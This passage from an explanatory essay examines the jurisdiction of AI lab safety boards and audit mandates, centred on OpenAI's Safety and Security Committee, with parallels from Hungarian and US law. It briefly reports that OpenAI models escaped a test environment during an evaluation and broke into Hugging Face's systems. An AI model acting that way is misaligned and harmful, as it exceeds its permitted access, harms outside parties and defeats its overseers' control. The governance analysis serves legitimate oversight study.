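# Jurisdictional limits on AI safety boards and external audit mandates

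## What safety boards and audit mandates are, and what sets their jurisdiction

Jurisdiction is the set of matters on which a body is entitled to act. Lawyers also call this "competence", in the sense of authority rather than ability. For example, a tax court cannot grant a divorce, however strong the case for one. All the bodies that oversee the companies building the most advanced AI, whether internal or external, likewise have limits on what they may examine, when they may examine it, and what they may do about the results.

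### Labs and the bodies inside them

A frontier AI lab is a company that builds AI models close to the limit of what anyone can build at the time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if it performs no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of general tests, and defines a developer as a company that trains such a model from scratch or significantly extends one. This excludes firms that only build products on someone else's model. The paper defines the frontier by capability because capability tracks risk more closely than computing power or spending does. That seems right, but the threshold rises whenever the leading models improve, so a rule for frontier developers can stop covering a company whose own models haven't improved.

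An AI lab must repeatedly decide whether a model is safe enough to keep training, to use, or to sell. Its safety framework is its published policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards. OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework. According to OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, the version in force in early 2025 allowed the company to deploy a model only if its risk score after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and to continue developing it only if the score was "high" or lower.

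A safety board is any body inside a lab, whether a committee of directors or a group of managers, whose job is to read the evaluation scores, ask whether the safeguards work, and intervene if they do not.

A safety committee made up of directors has more authority than one made up of managers. Directors can normally replace the chief executive, and a committee of directors acts with some of that power. Managers work for the chief executive, who can overrule them, though they will often know far more about the model, since they may have tested it themselves. OpenAI has both kinds of committee. Its Safety Advisory Group draws on staff from across the company, weighs risk levels and safeguards, and makes recommendations to leadership. Its Safety and Security Committee consists of directors and can delay a release.

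An advisory panel is a group, usually of outsiders, whose advice the company is free to ignore. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) introduces one made up of researchers who study how technology affects emotions and mental health. They advise, pose questions and help define healthy use of AI. OpenAI can make decisions without waiting for their advice, so the council is not a safety board in the sense used here.

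A body's name is a poor guide to its authority. The Safety and Security Committee began in 2024 as a body that made recommendations. It gained the authority to delay releases that September, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), but kept the same name. In autumn 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, addressed their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the bodies that "hold oversight responsibility for safety": the committee, the advisory group and a "Mission Advisory Council". The council's name does not show whether it can block anything.

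### Audits, evaluations and assessments

Outsiders also check labs, but the terms for these checks are used inconsistently. Brundage and colleagues offer usable definitions. Verification means confirming that a specific claim is true, such as a stated figure for the computing power used in training. Evaluation means measuring or analysing the properties of a model or of the organisation that runs it. An assessment is any activity that involves either. An audit is an assessment in which a qualified party systematically examines a company's activities, records, technology and claims, so that others can trust that the information is accurate or that the company meets a standard.

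Suppose a lab says its model cannot help an amateur make a pathogen. A biologist who spends a week trying to extract that help is evaluating the model. Someone who checks that the lab ran the tests it described, on the version it released, is verifying a claim. An auditor might do both, and would then assess against a pre-existing standard whether the lab has a working procedure for acting on bad results. A lab that announces "outside experts tested our model" has therefore reported an evaluation, not an audit.

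The scope of an audit or assessment is what it covers. A scope limitation is a restriction that keeps the auditor from evidence needed for a conclusion. An auditor who never sees the training records, for example, can still write a true report, but it will cover less. The assurance level is how much confidence the auditor claims in the conclusion, given the evidence they could examine. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels and place the best current practice at the lowest.

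An outsider's jurisdiction comes from an audit mandate, which is a law, order or contract that requires the outsider to check a company and defines what the check must cover. According to Brundage and colleagues, labs that gave outsiders non-public access at the start of 2026 typically did so through one-off contracts with terms the public rarely saw, and the labs had substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of the results. The labs therefore set much of the outsiders' jurisdiction themselves.

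A newer form of external check is the embedded assessor, an outside evaluator who works inside a lab with access to some internal systems and staff. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as embedded assessors.

The White House accord of September 2026 is a borderline case because it promises to create audit mandates but does not itself create them. President Trump signed it with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It commits each company to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the company's safety controls operate as intended. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains that the document is voluntary, carries no penalties, sets no detailed standards for what the auditor must test and names no auditors. The contracts that the companies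 sign with their auditors will set the jurisdiction, which could be wide or narrow and still comply with the one-page accord.

### The elements of jurisdiction

Seven factors determine the jurisdiction of a safety board or an auditor. The examples below all concern an invented lab, Larkspur, whose safety board is a committee of five directors.

Subject matter comes to mind first: which kinds of question the body may take up. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover four kinds of risk, namely deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, failures of information security such as theft of a model, and social harms such as addiction to AI. A charter that names one of the four leaves the rest to somebody else, or to nobody. Vague wording carries its own risk. OpenAI's committee has an approval right, which is a right that makes an action depend on the body's consent, over company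 actions "relating to safety and security". Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by critics of OpenAI's recent restructuring, points out that the company has never publicly said how it reads those words. *Larkspur's board may review "catastrophic misuse". The company's chatbot starts encouraging eating disorders. Nobody is misusing it and no single case is a catastrophe, so the board has nothing to review.*

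A body's jurisdiction also begins and ends at some stage in the life of a model. The lab trains the model, tests it, may put it to work inside the company, and may then release it. Internal deployment is the lab's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release. It is tempting to think that danger starts at release, since that is when strangers get their hands on the thing. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They did this during an evaluation. A body whose jurisdiction started at release would have had no decision in front of it. Two documents from the same company can draw this line in different places: the Preparedness Framework covers models in internal use, Not For Private Gain notes, while the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published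 in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European rules, largely applies to models deployed externally. *Larkspur's board reviews every public release. For eight months an unreleased model writes and runs code on the company's own servers. The board first hears of it when the marketing department picks a launch date.*

Then there is the matter of which legal entities the body covers, because "the lab" may be several organisations. OpenAI consists of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and a business under its control, OpenAI Group PBC. The letters stand for public benefit corporation, a form of company whose directors may, as Anthropic explains of its own Delaware charter, balance the stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives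 it the safety and security practices of all of OpenAI, the Group included, and without those last words it would be overseeing a charity while the business went its own way. *Larkspur trains its next model in a joint venture with a cloud provider and owns 49% of the venture. The board's charter covers Larkspur "and its controlled subsidiaries". The lawyers conclude that 49% is not control.*

Who can start a case? A trigger is the event or threshold that brings a decision before a safety board or an auditor, such as a test score, a planned launch or a serious incident. A referral is the act of sending a decision to a body that cannot take it up by itself. A body with own-initiative power can open a matter without waiting for a referral. OpenAI's 2024 announcement said that company leadership would brief the committee on safety evaluations for "major model releases", and a good deal hangs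 on who decides what is major. *Larkspur's managers must refer every "new model" to the board. They call the next one an update. The board has no own-initiative power and waits for a referral that never comes.*

Access to information can undo all the elements above. A board with a right to decide and no right to look will decide on whatever management chooses to show it. The chair of OpenAI's committee, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, has "full observation rights" at meetings of the for-profit company's board and access to the information that board receives about AI safety decisions, as Fortune (2025) reported. This gets him what the other directors see. It does not by itself get him what the engineers see, and Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee had heard about OpenAI's earlier containment failures before the Hugging Face break-in. Embedded assessors sit much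 closer to the evidence. OpenAI lists model checkpoints (saved copies of a model from partway through training), source code, training data and conversations with researchers among the things they may receive, but "based on what each evaluation needs", in the wording that ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes. Somebody has to judge the need. *Larkspur's board receives a two-page summary of the safety tests that reports no critical findings. The testers' notes describe three failures, which a manager graded "moderate".*

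What the body can order runs from very little to a great deal. It may only be able to recommend. It may be able to demand further tests, require particular safeguards, delay a release, forbid one, or stop a training run. A power to delay is weaker than it sounds if somebody else decides when the delay is over. A power to forbid has the opposite trouble: a board that can only block a launch outright, and can order nothing smaller, may find the measure too drastic for most of the problems it meets. *Larkspur's board can hold back a release for thirty days. It does so. On the thirty-first day the model goes out with the fault still in it, and nobody has broken a rule.*

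No charter anticipates everything, so the last element is who settles disputes about the limits. A court normally rules on its own jurisdiction, subject to appeal. A committee inside a company has no such default. If its charter is silent the question will probably go to the company's lawyers, who answer to management. Contracts with outsiders can do better, and OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessors do at least have a part on oversight and dispute resolution. *Larkspur's board thinks a new product that acts on users' computers counts as a "model release". The chief executive calls it a feature. The company's lawyer agrees with the chief executive, and there is nobody further to ask.*

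Whoever can rewrite the charter can change any of the seven. An entrenchment rule makes a body's powers harder to change than ordinary company policy, for instance by requiring the consent of someone outside management.

### The main bodies in late 2026

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and government adviser, joined OpenAI's committee in September 2026, when the OpenAI Foundation appointed him to its board. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, says its Long-Term Benefit Trust selects members of the company's board and gives advice. The trust therefore influences who makes the company's decisions, which is a different job from reviewing those decisions.

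Under the accord, each signatory is to designate an independent committee of its board to oversee the auditors' reports and see that the company fixes the problems. This layer of oversight mostly does not exist yet. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the White House said on 3 December that the companies would hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and would "aim" to have the board committee meet by 31 January 2027. It is unclear whether OpenAI's existing committee could fill that role, since it belongs to the Foundation's board and the accord refers to the company's own board.

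In the table, "accord committee" means this promised body. "Not checked" means a company may or may not have other bodies, and "none found" means a search turned up nothing.

| Company | Committees of directors | Other bodies |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee, at the Foundation; accord committee promised | Safety Advisory Group (managers); Mission Advisory Council (public description of its role: none found) |
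| Anthropic | Accord committee promised; others not checked | Long-Term Benefit Trust (selects directors, advises); management groups not checked |
| Google DeepMind | Accord committee promised by Google; others not checked | Not checked |
| Meta | Accord committee promised; others not checked | Not checked |
| Microsoft | Not among the accord's signatories; not checked | Not checked |
| xAI | Accord committee promised (the White House listed SpaceX in December); others not checked | Not checked |

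## How cutting jurisdiction weakens a body that stays in place

Cutting one element of an oversight body's jurisdiction, such as the subjects it may take up or the records it may see, can remove most of its effect even if it keeps its name, members and budget. AI labs have had safety boards for only a few years, so the well-documented cases come from courts and government inspectors. The most fully documented case is from Hungary, and it ended in July 2026.

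### Hungary's Constitutional Court and the 98% tax

Hungary's Constitutional Court can annul acts of parliament that conflict with the constitution. For years it mostly left taxes alone, but between 2006 and 2008 it struck down three tax laws, including a luxury tax, according to its 2014 reply to a conference questionnaire. In 1995 it had also told an earlier government that an economic emergency does not suspend constitutional guarantees. So when Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won a two-thirds majority in April 2010 and sought new revenue, it had some reason to worry about the Court.

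Hungary introduced a retroactive 98% tax on public-sector severance pay above HUF 2 million, then about €7,300. The Constitutional Court annulled the tax in October 2010. On 26 October János Lázár, who led the Fidesz group in parliament, tabled a constitutional amendment to cut the Court's powers.

Fidesz was cutting the Constitutional Court's jurisdiction because of what the Court might do next. *Constitutional Court Curtailed*, which the Budapest research firm Political Capital wrote while the bill was pending, reports that the government expected about HUF 1 billion from the severance tax in 2010. It expected HUF 400 billion that year and 700 billion the next from new surtaxes on banks, chain stores, energy companies and telecoms companies, together with a plan to divert employees' private pension contributions to the state. The Court had not ruled on any of these. Political Capital called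 the severance tax a pretext, and the ratio of 400 to 1 makes that hard to dispute.

The government had a reasonable fiscal argument for limiting the court's powers. It had promised a deficit of 3.8% of GDP (gross domestic product, the country's yearly output) for 2010 and 2.8% for 2011, and it could not meet those targets without the new revenue. JURIST's *Hungary Parliament restricts Constitutional Court’s powers* adds that Hungary was under the European Union's procedure for countries with excessive deficits. A single ruling could seriously disrupt a budget. In June 2010, Romania's constitutional court had struck down a pension overhaul, and the International Monetary Fund had responded by postponing its review of a €20 billion loan. Orbán's spokesman also argued that a new era required a new constitution, but that reasoning would justify any cut to the court's powers.

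Lázár's first draft would have barred the Court from ruling on any subject on which Hungarians may not hold a referendum, including treaty obligations, the armed forces and declarations of emergency. Even right-wing newspapers objected, and it was unclear whether Fidesz's allies, the Christian Democrats, would vote for it. The version that parliament adopted on 16 November covered only budgets and taxes. It passed by 261 votes to 103, three votes above the two-thirds threshold of 258 in the 386-seat parliament. Parliament then immediately reinstated the severance tax, according to *Hungary*, an analysis by the Warsaw research centre OSW.

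### What the Court could still review

The limit later moved into Article 37(4) of the new constitution, the Fundamental Law, which took effect in January 2012. It covered laws on the central budget, central taxes, duties, contributions and customs, and the central conditions for local taxes. The Court could test these laws only against four groups of rights:

- life and human dignity
- the protection of personal data
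- freedom of thought, conscience and religion
- rights related to Hungarian citizenship

It could also annul such a law if parliament had broken the constitution's procedural rules in making it. Article 37(4) restricted both review and annulment, although OSW read the 2010 amendment as removing only the power to annul.

Somebody challenging a tax would normally argue that the state was taking their property or stifling their business. Chronowski, Varju and colleagues, who surveyed Hungarian constitutional law after 2010, list property, social rights, freedom of enterprise and the right to a profession among the rights that the restriction left "defenceless". The four groups of rights that remained are serious protections, but very few tax laws threaten freedom of religion, for example.

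Article 37(4) applied only to review of laws already in force, so the Court could still examine an act before promulgation. But that route made little difference in practice if the President of the Republic, whom parliament elects, chose not to use it.

In May 2011 the Court struck down part of the reinstated severance tax, this time on the ground of human dignity. According to Diplomacy & Trade's *Constitutional Court scraps 98-percent special tax* (2011), the justices held that taxing income earned between 2005 and 2009 violated people's dignity, and they ordered the tax authority to pay refunds. For income from 2010, parliament would have to pass a new law or refund the tax on request. The tax stayed in force for 2011. Lázár called the ruling contrary to Hungary's interests and promised another bill.

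*Pioneering Decision of the Constitutional Court of Hungary*, an article in the tax journal *Intertax*, calls the use of human dignity unusual because nobody had argued tax cases this way before. The argument worked for people who had spent their severance pay years earlier and then faced a bill for nearly all of the part above the threshold. It would probably be much harder to apply to banks and supermarket chains, which have no human dignity to violate, and most of the HUF 400 billion came from those companies. The Court regained the case that had started the dispute, but the measures involving the most money remained outside its jurisdiction.

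Some taxpayers had more success outside Hungary's courts. In *N.K.M. v. Hungary* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the 98% tax had violated a dismissed civil servant's right to property, one of the grounds on which Hungary's Constitutional Court could no longer strike down a tax.

### A temporary limit that lasted fifteen years

The 2012 constitution applied the limit only as long as state debt exceeded half of GDP. Fidesz pointed to this apparent sunset clause when critics complained, but debt stayed well above the threshold. *Oda a Fidesz bosszúja* (Windisch, 2026), an article for the news site 444, reports that debt stood between 75% and 80% of GDP for most of the following years. It reached its lowest level, 65%, at the end of 2019 and was back at 77.9% by the end of March 2026.

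In 2013 parliament added Article 37(5), under which laws that had taken effect while debt was above the line would stay shielded for that period even after debt fell below it. Anyone considering a temporary limit on a safety board should check how often the condition for ending it has been met in the past.

The same constitution also changed who could start a case. Until the end of 2011, anyone could challenge any Hungarian law without showing a personal interest. From 2012, according to the Court's 2014 reply, only the government, a quarter of the members of parliament, the human rights commissioner, the head of the supreme court and the prosecutor general could bring general challenges. Individuals could instead file a new type of complaint against official acts and court judgments that violated their own rights.

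Was that a bad trade? *Transformation of the Hungarian Constitutional Court*, an article from the *German Law Journal* that Cambridge University Press put online in 2019, thinks it was justified, and holds that the Court still helped to keep the branches of government in balance despite the "substantial restrictions" on financial laws. There is something to this. In 2012 the Court annulled rules that made living on the street an offence, a subject the cut did not touch. (Parliament responded the next year by writing permission for such rules into the constitution.)

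Hungary is difficult to use as evidence because Fidesz also changed how parliament picks the justices, and filled the seats without the opposition. If the Court became more deferential to the government after 2010, some of that is due to who sat on it. The effect of the jurisdiction cut can be isolated only where the legal text itself stopped the Court from ruling, as with property claims against taxes.

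### The repeal of 2026

Hungary lifted the limits in July 2026, after fifteen years and eight months. A new party, Tisza, had beaten Fidesz in April and won its own two-thirds majority. Parliament passed the constitution's seventeenth amendment on 13 July by 139 votes to 6, as 24.hu's *Véget ér Sulyok Tamás államfői megbízatása* (2026) reported, while Fidesz and the Christian Democrats boycotted the session. The amendment took effect on 19 July. According to the law firm CMS's *Hungary adopts constitutional reform and major tax package*, it repealed both paragraphs of Article 37, so the Court can again test budget and tax laws against the whole constitution. The ban on referendums about the same subjects, from which Lázár had taken his list in 2010, remains in the official text published by Nemzeti Jogszabálytár, the state's legal database.

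In *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments* (2026), Fazekas, Kádár and Novoszádek, lawyers at the Hungarian Helsinki Committee human rights group, welcome the restoration of the Court's jurisdiction but are much less happy with how it was done. The government gave the public five days to comment. The amendment that restored the jurisdiction also introduced an age limit of 70, which ended the terms of four of the fifteen justices on 1 September.

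Fidesz and its allies then asked the Court to strike down parts of the new amendment, including the age limit. On 17 August the Court refused, mainly for lack of jurisdiction, as Infostart's *Magyar Péter* (2026) reported. The constitution lets the Court review whether parliament followed the right procedure in amending it, but forbids the Court to review an amendment's content. Verfassungsblog (2026) explains that the justices saw the petitions as complaints about content presented as complaints about procedure. The Fidesz majority had itself added the ban on reviewing content in 2013, in an amendment that Chronowski and colleagues describe as drawing the sharpest criticism of all.

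### Ex parte McCardle

Congress similarly cut the US Supreme Court's jurisdiction in 1868, though with more justification. After the Civil War, the army governed most of the defeated South under the Reconstruction Acts. In 1867 it arrested William McCardle, a Mississippi newspaper editor, over articles attacking its rule, and held him for trial by a military commission. He asked a federal court for a writ of habeas corpus, an order that makes a jailer justify a detention. When that court refused, he appealed to the Supreme Court under a statute Congress had passed earlier that year.

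The justices agreed that they had jurisdiction and heard the case in March 1868. Before they decided it, Congress repealed the part of the statute that allowed the appeal, overriding President Andrew Johnson's veto. The Court unanimously dismissed the case in *Ex parte McCardle* (1869). Chief Justice Salmon Chase wrote that the Constitution lets Congress make exceptions to the Court's power to hear appeals, and that the justices would not inquire into Congress's motives for making one.

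In 1866 the Supreme Court had ruled that the army could not try civilians where the ordinary courts were open. It was widely known that Republicans in Congress cut the Court's jurisdiction because they feared it would now strike down the Reconstruction Acts, which required the Southern states to let Black men vote. There is every reason to think Reconstruction was worth protecting, and so that the cut served a good cause. But the cut also prevented the justices from using McCardle's appeal to decide whether the army had any right to hold him.

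The repeal had removed only appeals under the 1867 statute, and Chase's opinion closed by hinting that an older route, dating from the Judiciary Act of 1789, was still open. Later in 1869, Edward Yerger, another Mississippian in army custody, used that route, and the Court accepted jurisdiction in *Ex parte Yerger*. The government then handed Yerger over to the civil authorities, and the Court never ruled on the Reconstruction Acts. The surviving route had some force, since it got a man out of military custody, but Congress still avoided the ruling it feared.

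### The inspector general who needed permission

An inspector general is an official inside a US government department who audits and investigates that department. The Inspector General Act of 1978 gives inspectors general access to "all records" available to their departments. For years the Justice Department's inspector general interpreted this phrase literally and received the records. In 2010, lawyers at the FBI, which is part of the department, began withholding some of them.

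In July 2015 the department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose legal opinions the executive branch normally treats as binding, concluded that "all records" did not override the secrecy rules for wiretaps, grand jury proceedings and certain consumer credit information. The inspector general could still see such material when an exception to those rules applied, and the office thought exceptions would cover many of his reviews. But department officials would decide whether an exception applied. Michael Horowitz, the inspector general at the time, objected that an overseer who needs permission from the people he oversees is not independent.

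The lawyers' reasoning was reasonable. Wiretap and grand jury secrecy protects people who may never be charged, and under an old principle, a general statute does not implicitly repeal a specific one. If Congress wanted inspectors general to see everything, it could say so plainly. It did so in December 2016 with the Inspector General Empowerment Act, which gives them access despite any other law, unless Congress has passed a provision that expressly names inspectors general and limits their access.

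This case shows, more than the other two, how little it can take to cut a body's jurisdiction. No legislature voted for the cut, and the wording of the 1978 Act did not change. The inspector general could open the same investigations in January 2016 as in January 2015, but he had a weaker claim to the evidence because the department's own lawyers had settled a dispute about the department's records. An AI lab whose charter doesn't address such disputes has the same arrangement.

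Congress fixed this within seventeen months of the opinion, while Hungary took more than fifteen years. The obvious difference is who had to reverse the cut. Congress had not made it, and wanted the information that inspectors general gather. In Hungary, only a two-thirds majority could reverse the amendment, and until 2026 only the party that wrote the amendment had that majority.

### Why cut instead of abolish?

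Jacob Hacker's article *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (2004) explains how Americans lost social protection even though conservatives largely failed to repeal the big social programmes. Jobs and families changed, the programmes did not keep up, and people lost protection even where the laws did not change. Hacker calls this drift. Political scientists used to look mainly at the moments when an institution is founded or destroyed, an approach that misses this kind of change.

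In *Beyond Continuity* (2005), Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen describe drift as one of several kinds of gradual change. Layering means attaching new rules to an institution while leaving the old ones in place. Article 37(4) is a very clear example, because the constitution kept the Court's general power to annul laws while a new paragraph further down removed much of that power. Conversion means putting existing rules to a new use, usually by reinterpreting them, and the 2015 legal opinion comes close to that. Drift can happen without anyone intending it, as with the unreleased model at Larkspur, the invented lab.

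In *Explaining Institutional Change* (2010), James Mahoney and Thelen tried to predict which kind of change will occur. Their prediction depends on whether defenders of the status quo can block a formal change and on how much room the rules leave for interpretation.

| | Rules leave little room | Rules leave much room |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders can block change | Layering | Drift |
| Defenders cannot block change | Displacement (new rules replace the old) | Conversion |

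Hungary fits this badly. Fidesz had the votes to abolish the Court and was about to replace the whole constitution anyway, so the Court's defenders could block nothing. We would expect displacement in that case, yet Fidesz kept the Court and added a paragraph limiting its jurisdiction. Either formal votes are a poor measure of who can block what, or a weakened court was more useful to Fidesz than no court, and probably both are true.

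Abolishing a body frightens everyone who might ever need it, while cutting its jurisdiction hurts only people with one kind of case, many of whom do not yet know that they will have one. Even so, the cut in Hungary met resistance. Political Capital reported the biggest outcry since Fidesz had come to power, and the bill was narrowed between October and November. The US Congress followed the same pattern in 1868. In January the House passed a bill that would have required two-thirds of the justices to agree before the Supreme Court could annul an act of Congress, but the Senate never passed it. Two months later both houses passed the narrow repeal that ended McCardle's appeal.

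Leaving a body in place is useful to those who cut its jurisdiction, because it continues its other work and its existence reassures people. The body also turns away the excluded cases itself, as when Chief Justice Chase dismissed McCardle's appeal after Congress withdrew the Supreme Court's jurisdiction. Critics then have very little to point to. Nobody can say which of the HUF 400 billion in measures the Hungarian Constitutional Court would have annulled, so nobody can say how much harm the amendment did.

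A party that cuts an oversight body's jurisdiction may want it restored after losing power, as Fidesz did in August 2026. A cut is also easier to reverse than abolition. Hungary in 2026 still had a constitutional court with justices, procedures and decades of case law, and restoring its jurisdiction took the repeal of two paragraphs. Rebuilding an abolished court would have been much more work. Supporters of an oversight body should therefore usually accept a cut over abolition and contest its wording.

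### A worked example

How much does one cut matter if everything else stays the same? Suppose Larkspur's managers make 100 decisions in a year that affect safety, and that the board checks a decision only if all five of these conditions hold:

1. The decision falls within the board's subject matter.
2. It sets off a trigger.
3. Somebody refers it in time.
4. The board gets the facts.
5. The board can order a measure that fits the problem.

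Suppose each of the five conditions holds for 90% of decisions, and whether one holds doesn't affect the chance that the others do. The board then checks 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of decisions, far fewer than the 90% one might have guessed from reading the charter clause by clause.

Suppose management now rewrites one clause so that its condition holds for only half of all decisions, while the other four conditions still hold for 90% each. The board then checks 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 33 of every 100 decisions. Rewriting any of the five clauses this way would have the same effect, so management can pick the one that attracts the least attention.

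The numbers are invented, and the assumption of independence is doubtful. The same managers often decide whether a launch counts as a new model, whether to refer it, and what goes into the summary for the board. If they want to avoid a review they will fail on several conditions at once. The failures would then pile up on the same decisions instead of spreading out, and that changes the totals a good deal:

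| How the failures fall | Decisions checked, all five conditions at 90% | Decisions checked, one condition at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| On the same decisions as far as possible | 90 | 50 |
| Independently | 59 | 33 |
| Never on the same decision | 50 | 10 |

Real labs probably fall somewhere between the first row and the second. The board then checks more decisions than the simple sum would give, but the decisions it misses are the ones somebody wanted it to miss.

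The main weakness of counting decisions is that the count ignores how much risk each one carries. Suppose 5 of the 100 decisions carry 80% of the risk because they concern the most capable models, and a new clause removes those five from the board's subject matter. If the conditions are independent, the board still checks about 56 decisions a year instead of 59, and its annual report looks much the same. But the share of the risk that it checks falls from 59% to about 12%.

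Money is the closest thing to a measurement of this effect in the three cases. On Political Capital's figures, the severance tax, the part the Court managed to rule on again in 2011, made up 0.25% of the 2010 revenue at stake. But revenue is a crude measure of harm, because a retired civil servant who owed 98% of the top slice of her severance pay may have suffered more than any bank did.

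## The written powers of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can hold back a model that the company wants to release. Since October 2025, that power has been part of an agreement with California's attorney general. The agreement is public, but several of the most important phrases in its four paragraphs on the committee depend on documents that OpenAI has kept private.

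### From adviser to overseer

OpenAI created the committee in May 2024 to make recommendations to its board, beginning with a 90-day review of the company's safety and security processes. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that chief executive Sam Altman left the panel in 2024, which many saw as making it more independent.

On 16 September 2024 OpenAI announced that the panel would become an independent oversight committee of the board. Zico Kolter, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, who heads the question-and-answer site Quora, Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command, and Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's top lawyer. The committee would receive regular reports on current and future models and approve the framework that sets the criteria for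 launches. It would also have authority, "along with the full board", to delay a release. That wording leaves it unclear whether the committee could stop a launch that the rest of the board wanted.

Three months later OpenAI proposed a restructuring that could have left the committee with nothing to do. A public benefit corporation (PBC) would run the business, and the nonprofit would fund charitable work in health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain, a coalition of critics, pointed out in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) that the nonprofit would have had no more control over the business than any minority shareholder.

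The attorneys general of California and Delaware had a say in OpenAI's restructuring because OpenAI began as a charity. California's attorney general supervises charities with assets in the state, and Delaware's represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated there. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Under pressure from both attorneys general, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control of the new company. In October 2025 they dropped any objection to the revised plan in return for 20 commitments, several of which concern the committee.

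The nonprofit still lost a great deal of jurisdiction. Until 2025 it had management-level control of the whole business. Now it chooses the PBC's directors and has approval rights over safety and security, while the PBC decides nearly everything else. Not For Private Gain calls this a significant downgrade from the old structure and a substantial improvement on the December 2024 proposal, and both descriptions are fair. The nonprofit's direct say over what the company does is now limited to matters that count as "safety and security."

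### The duty to consider only the mission

Paragraphs 8 to 11 of the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) set out the committee's position. Under paragraph 8, the certificate of incorporation of OpenAI's public benefit corporation (PBC) must require its directors to consider only OpenAI's mission on "safety and security issues related to the OpenAI enterprise". The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that roughly matches or exceeds human ability across most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. Directors of a PBC would normally give some weight to stockholders' profits, but OpenAI's directors may not do so on these issues.

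The duty clearly covers everything the committee's members do and decide in that role. This helps the committee, because a matter becomes a safety and security issue once the committee acts on it, but it doesn't help with matters the committee never hears about.

The agreement does not define the phrase further. Kolter told O'Brien that it covers "the entire swath of safety and security issues", and his examples ranged from bioweapons and theft of model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) to the effect of chatbots on people's mental health. On that reading, the committee could take up the case of the chatbot from Larkspur, the invented lab, that encouraged eating disorders.

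It is harder to tell whether a business decision that affects safety, such as signing a contract with the Pentagon, counts as a safety and security issue. Not For Private Gain (2026) asked OpenAI to disclose whether the committee had reviewed the Pentagon contract it signed. In 2025, the coalition had complained that the mission-only duty did not explicitly extend to lobbying, where profit and mission can also conflict.

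The duty also restricts directors less than it appears to, because people disagree about what the mission requires. In a post quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that a future with widely distributed power over AI is safer. A director who agrees with them can vote for a fast release without considering money.

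Financial interests can also influence the committee through the OpenAI Foundation, which received 26% of the PBC in the restructuring, a stake then worth about $130 billion. The Foundation also received a warrant that will bring it more shares if the PBC's stock rises at least tenfold within 15 years. A director who must ignore stockholders' profits could still reason that a lucrative release would benefit humanity by helping the Foundation pay for medical research. Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant could push the committee to move faster. There is no public evidence that it has, although it is hard to imagine what such evidence would look like.

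The PBC's directors initially decide whether a question concerns safety and security. The duty in paragraph 8 applies to directors and committee members, so it does not personally bind an engineering manager who picks the test environment for a dangerous model. The duty becomes relevant when the choice reaches the board or the committee.

### Oversight of development and deployment

Paragraph 9 of the agreement with the California Attorney General keeps the committee at the Foundation and preserves the powers that the nonprofit's board gave it on 15 September 2024, the day before OpenAI's announcement. The board did so by unanimous written consent, a resolution that every director signs instead of voting at a meeting. The agreement quotes only one item from the resolution: "overseeing and reviewing the safety and security processes and practices" of the nonprofit and the affiliates it controls,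 "with respect to model development and deployment".

"Development" is the most important word in that sentence because it covers training and testing, so the committee's oversight starts long before a model has any customers. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, and it would be hard to argue that evaluating an unreleased model is not part of developing it.

"Deployment" is vaguer. It could mean only public release, or it could also include internal use. The difference usually will not matter, since a model that staff use before its launch is probably still in development, but it would matter for a finished model that the company kept for its own use.

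The larger gap comes from the phrase "processes and practices". A manager could let the committee review how OpenAI designs its test environments in general but refuse to show it the plan for next week's test. However, the agreement introduces the quoted item with "including", so the resolution contains other powers, one of which may cover individual decisions. The limit to controlled affiliates also excludes joint ventures like the one in which Larkspur owned 49%.

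The Foundation's board wrote the resolution, so it is the natural body to interpret it. Most of its directors also sit on the board of the company whose practices are under review.

### The approval right

An approval right gives the committee far more power than oversight, which lets it ask questions. Paragraph 9 required the Foundation and the PBC to sign a separate contract giving the committee "an effective approval right, consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization" (the October 2025 restructuring). The right covers PBC actions "relating to safety and security as described above", which presumably refers to model development and deployment.

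"Effective" has two plausible meanings. It may mean that the right has to work in practice, or that the committee gets the equivalent of an approval right without formal votes, for example because the company goes ahead unless the committee objects. Under the second arrangement, the committee approves a file by default if it is too busy to read it.

"Consistent with current practice" is the bigger problem, because it defines the committee's future rights by what it has done in the past. A few days after the agreement, Kolter told O'Brien that the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met", and that the agreements largely confirmed powers it already had. This is a reasonable promise from OpenAI's side, since it means that the restructuring took nothing away from the committee. But the committee had been an oversight body for only thirteen months, and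 what it did in that time became the standard for its future rights. OpenAI has the records of that period.

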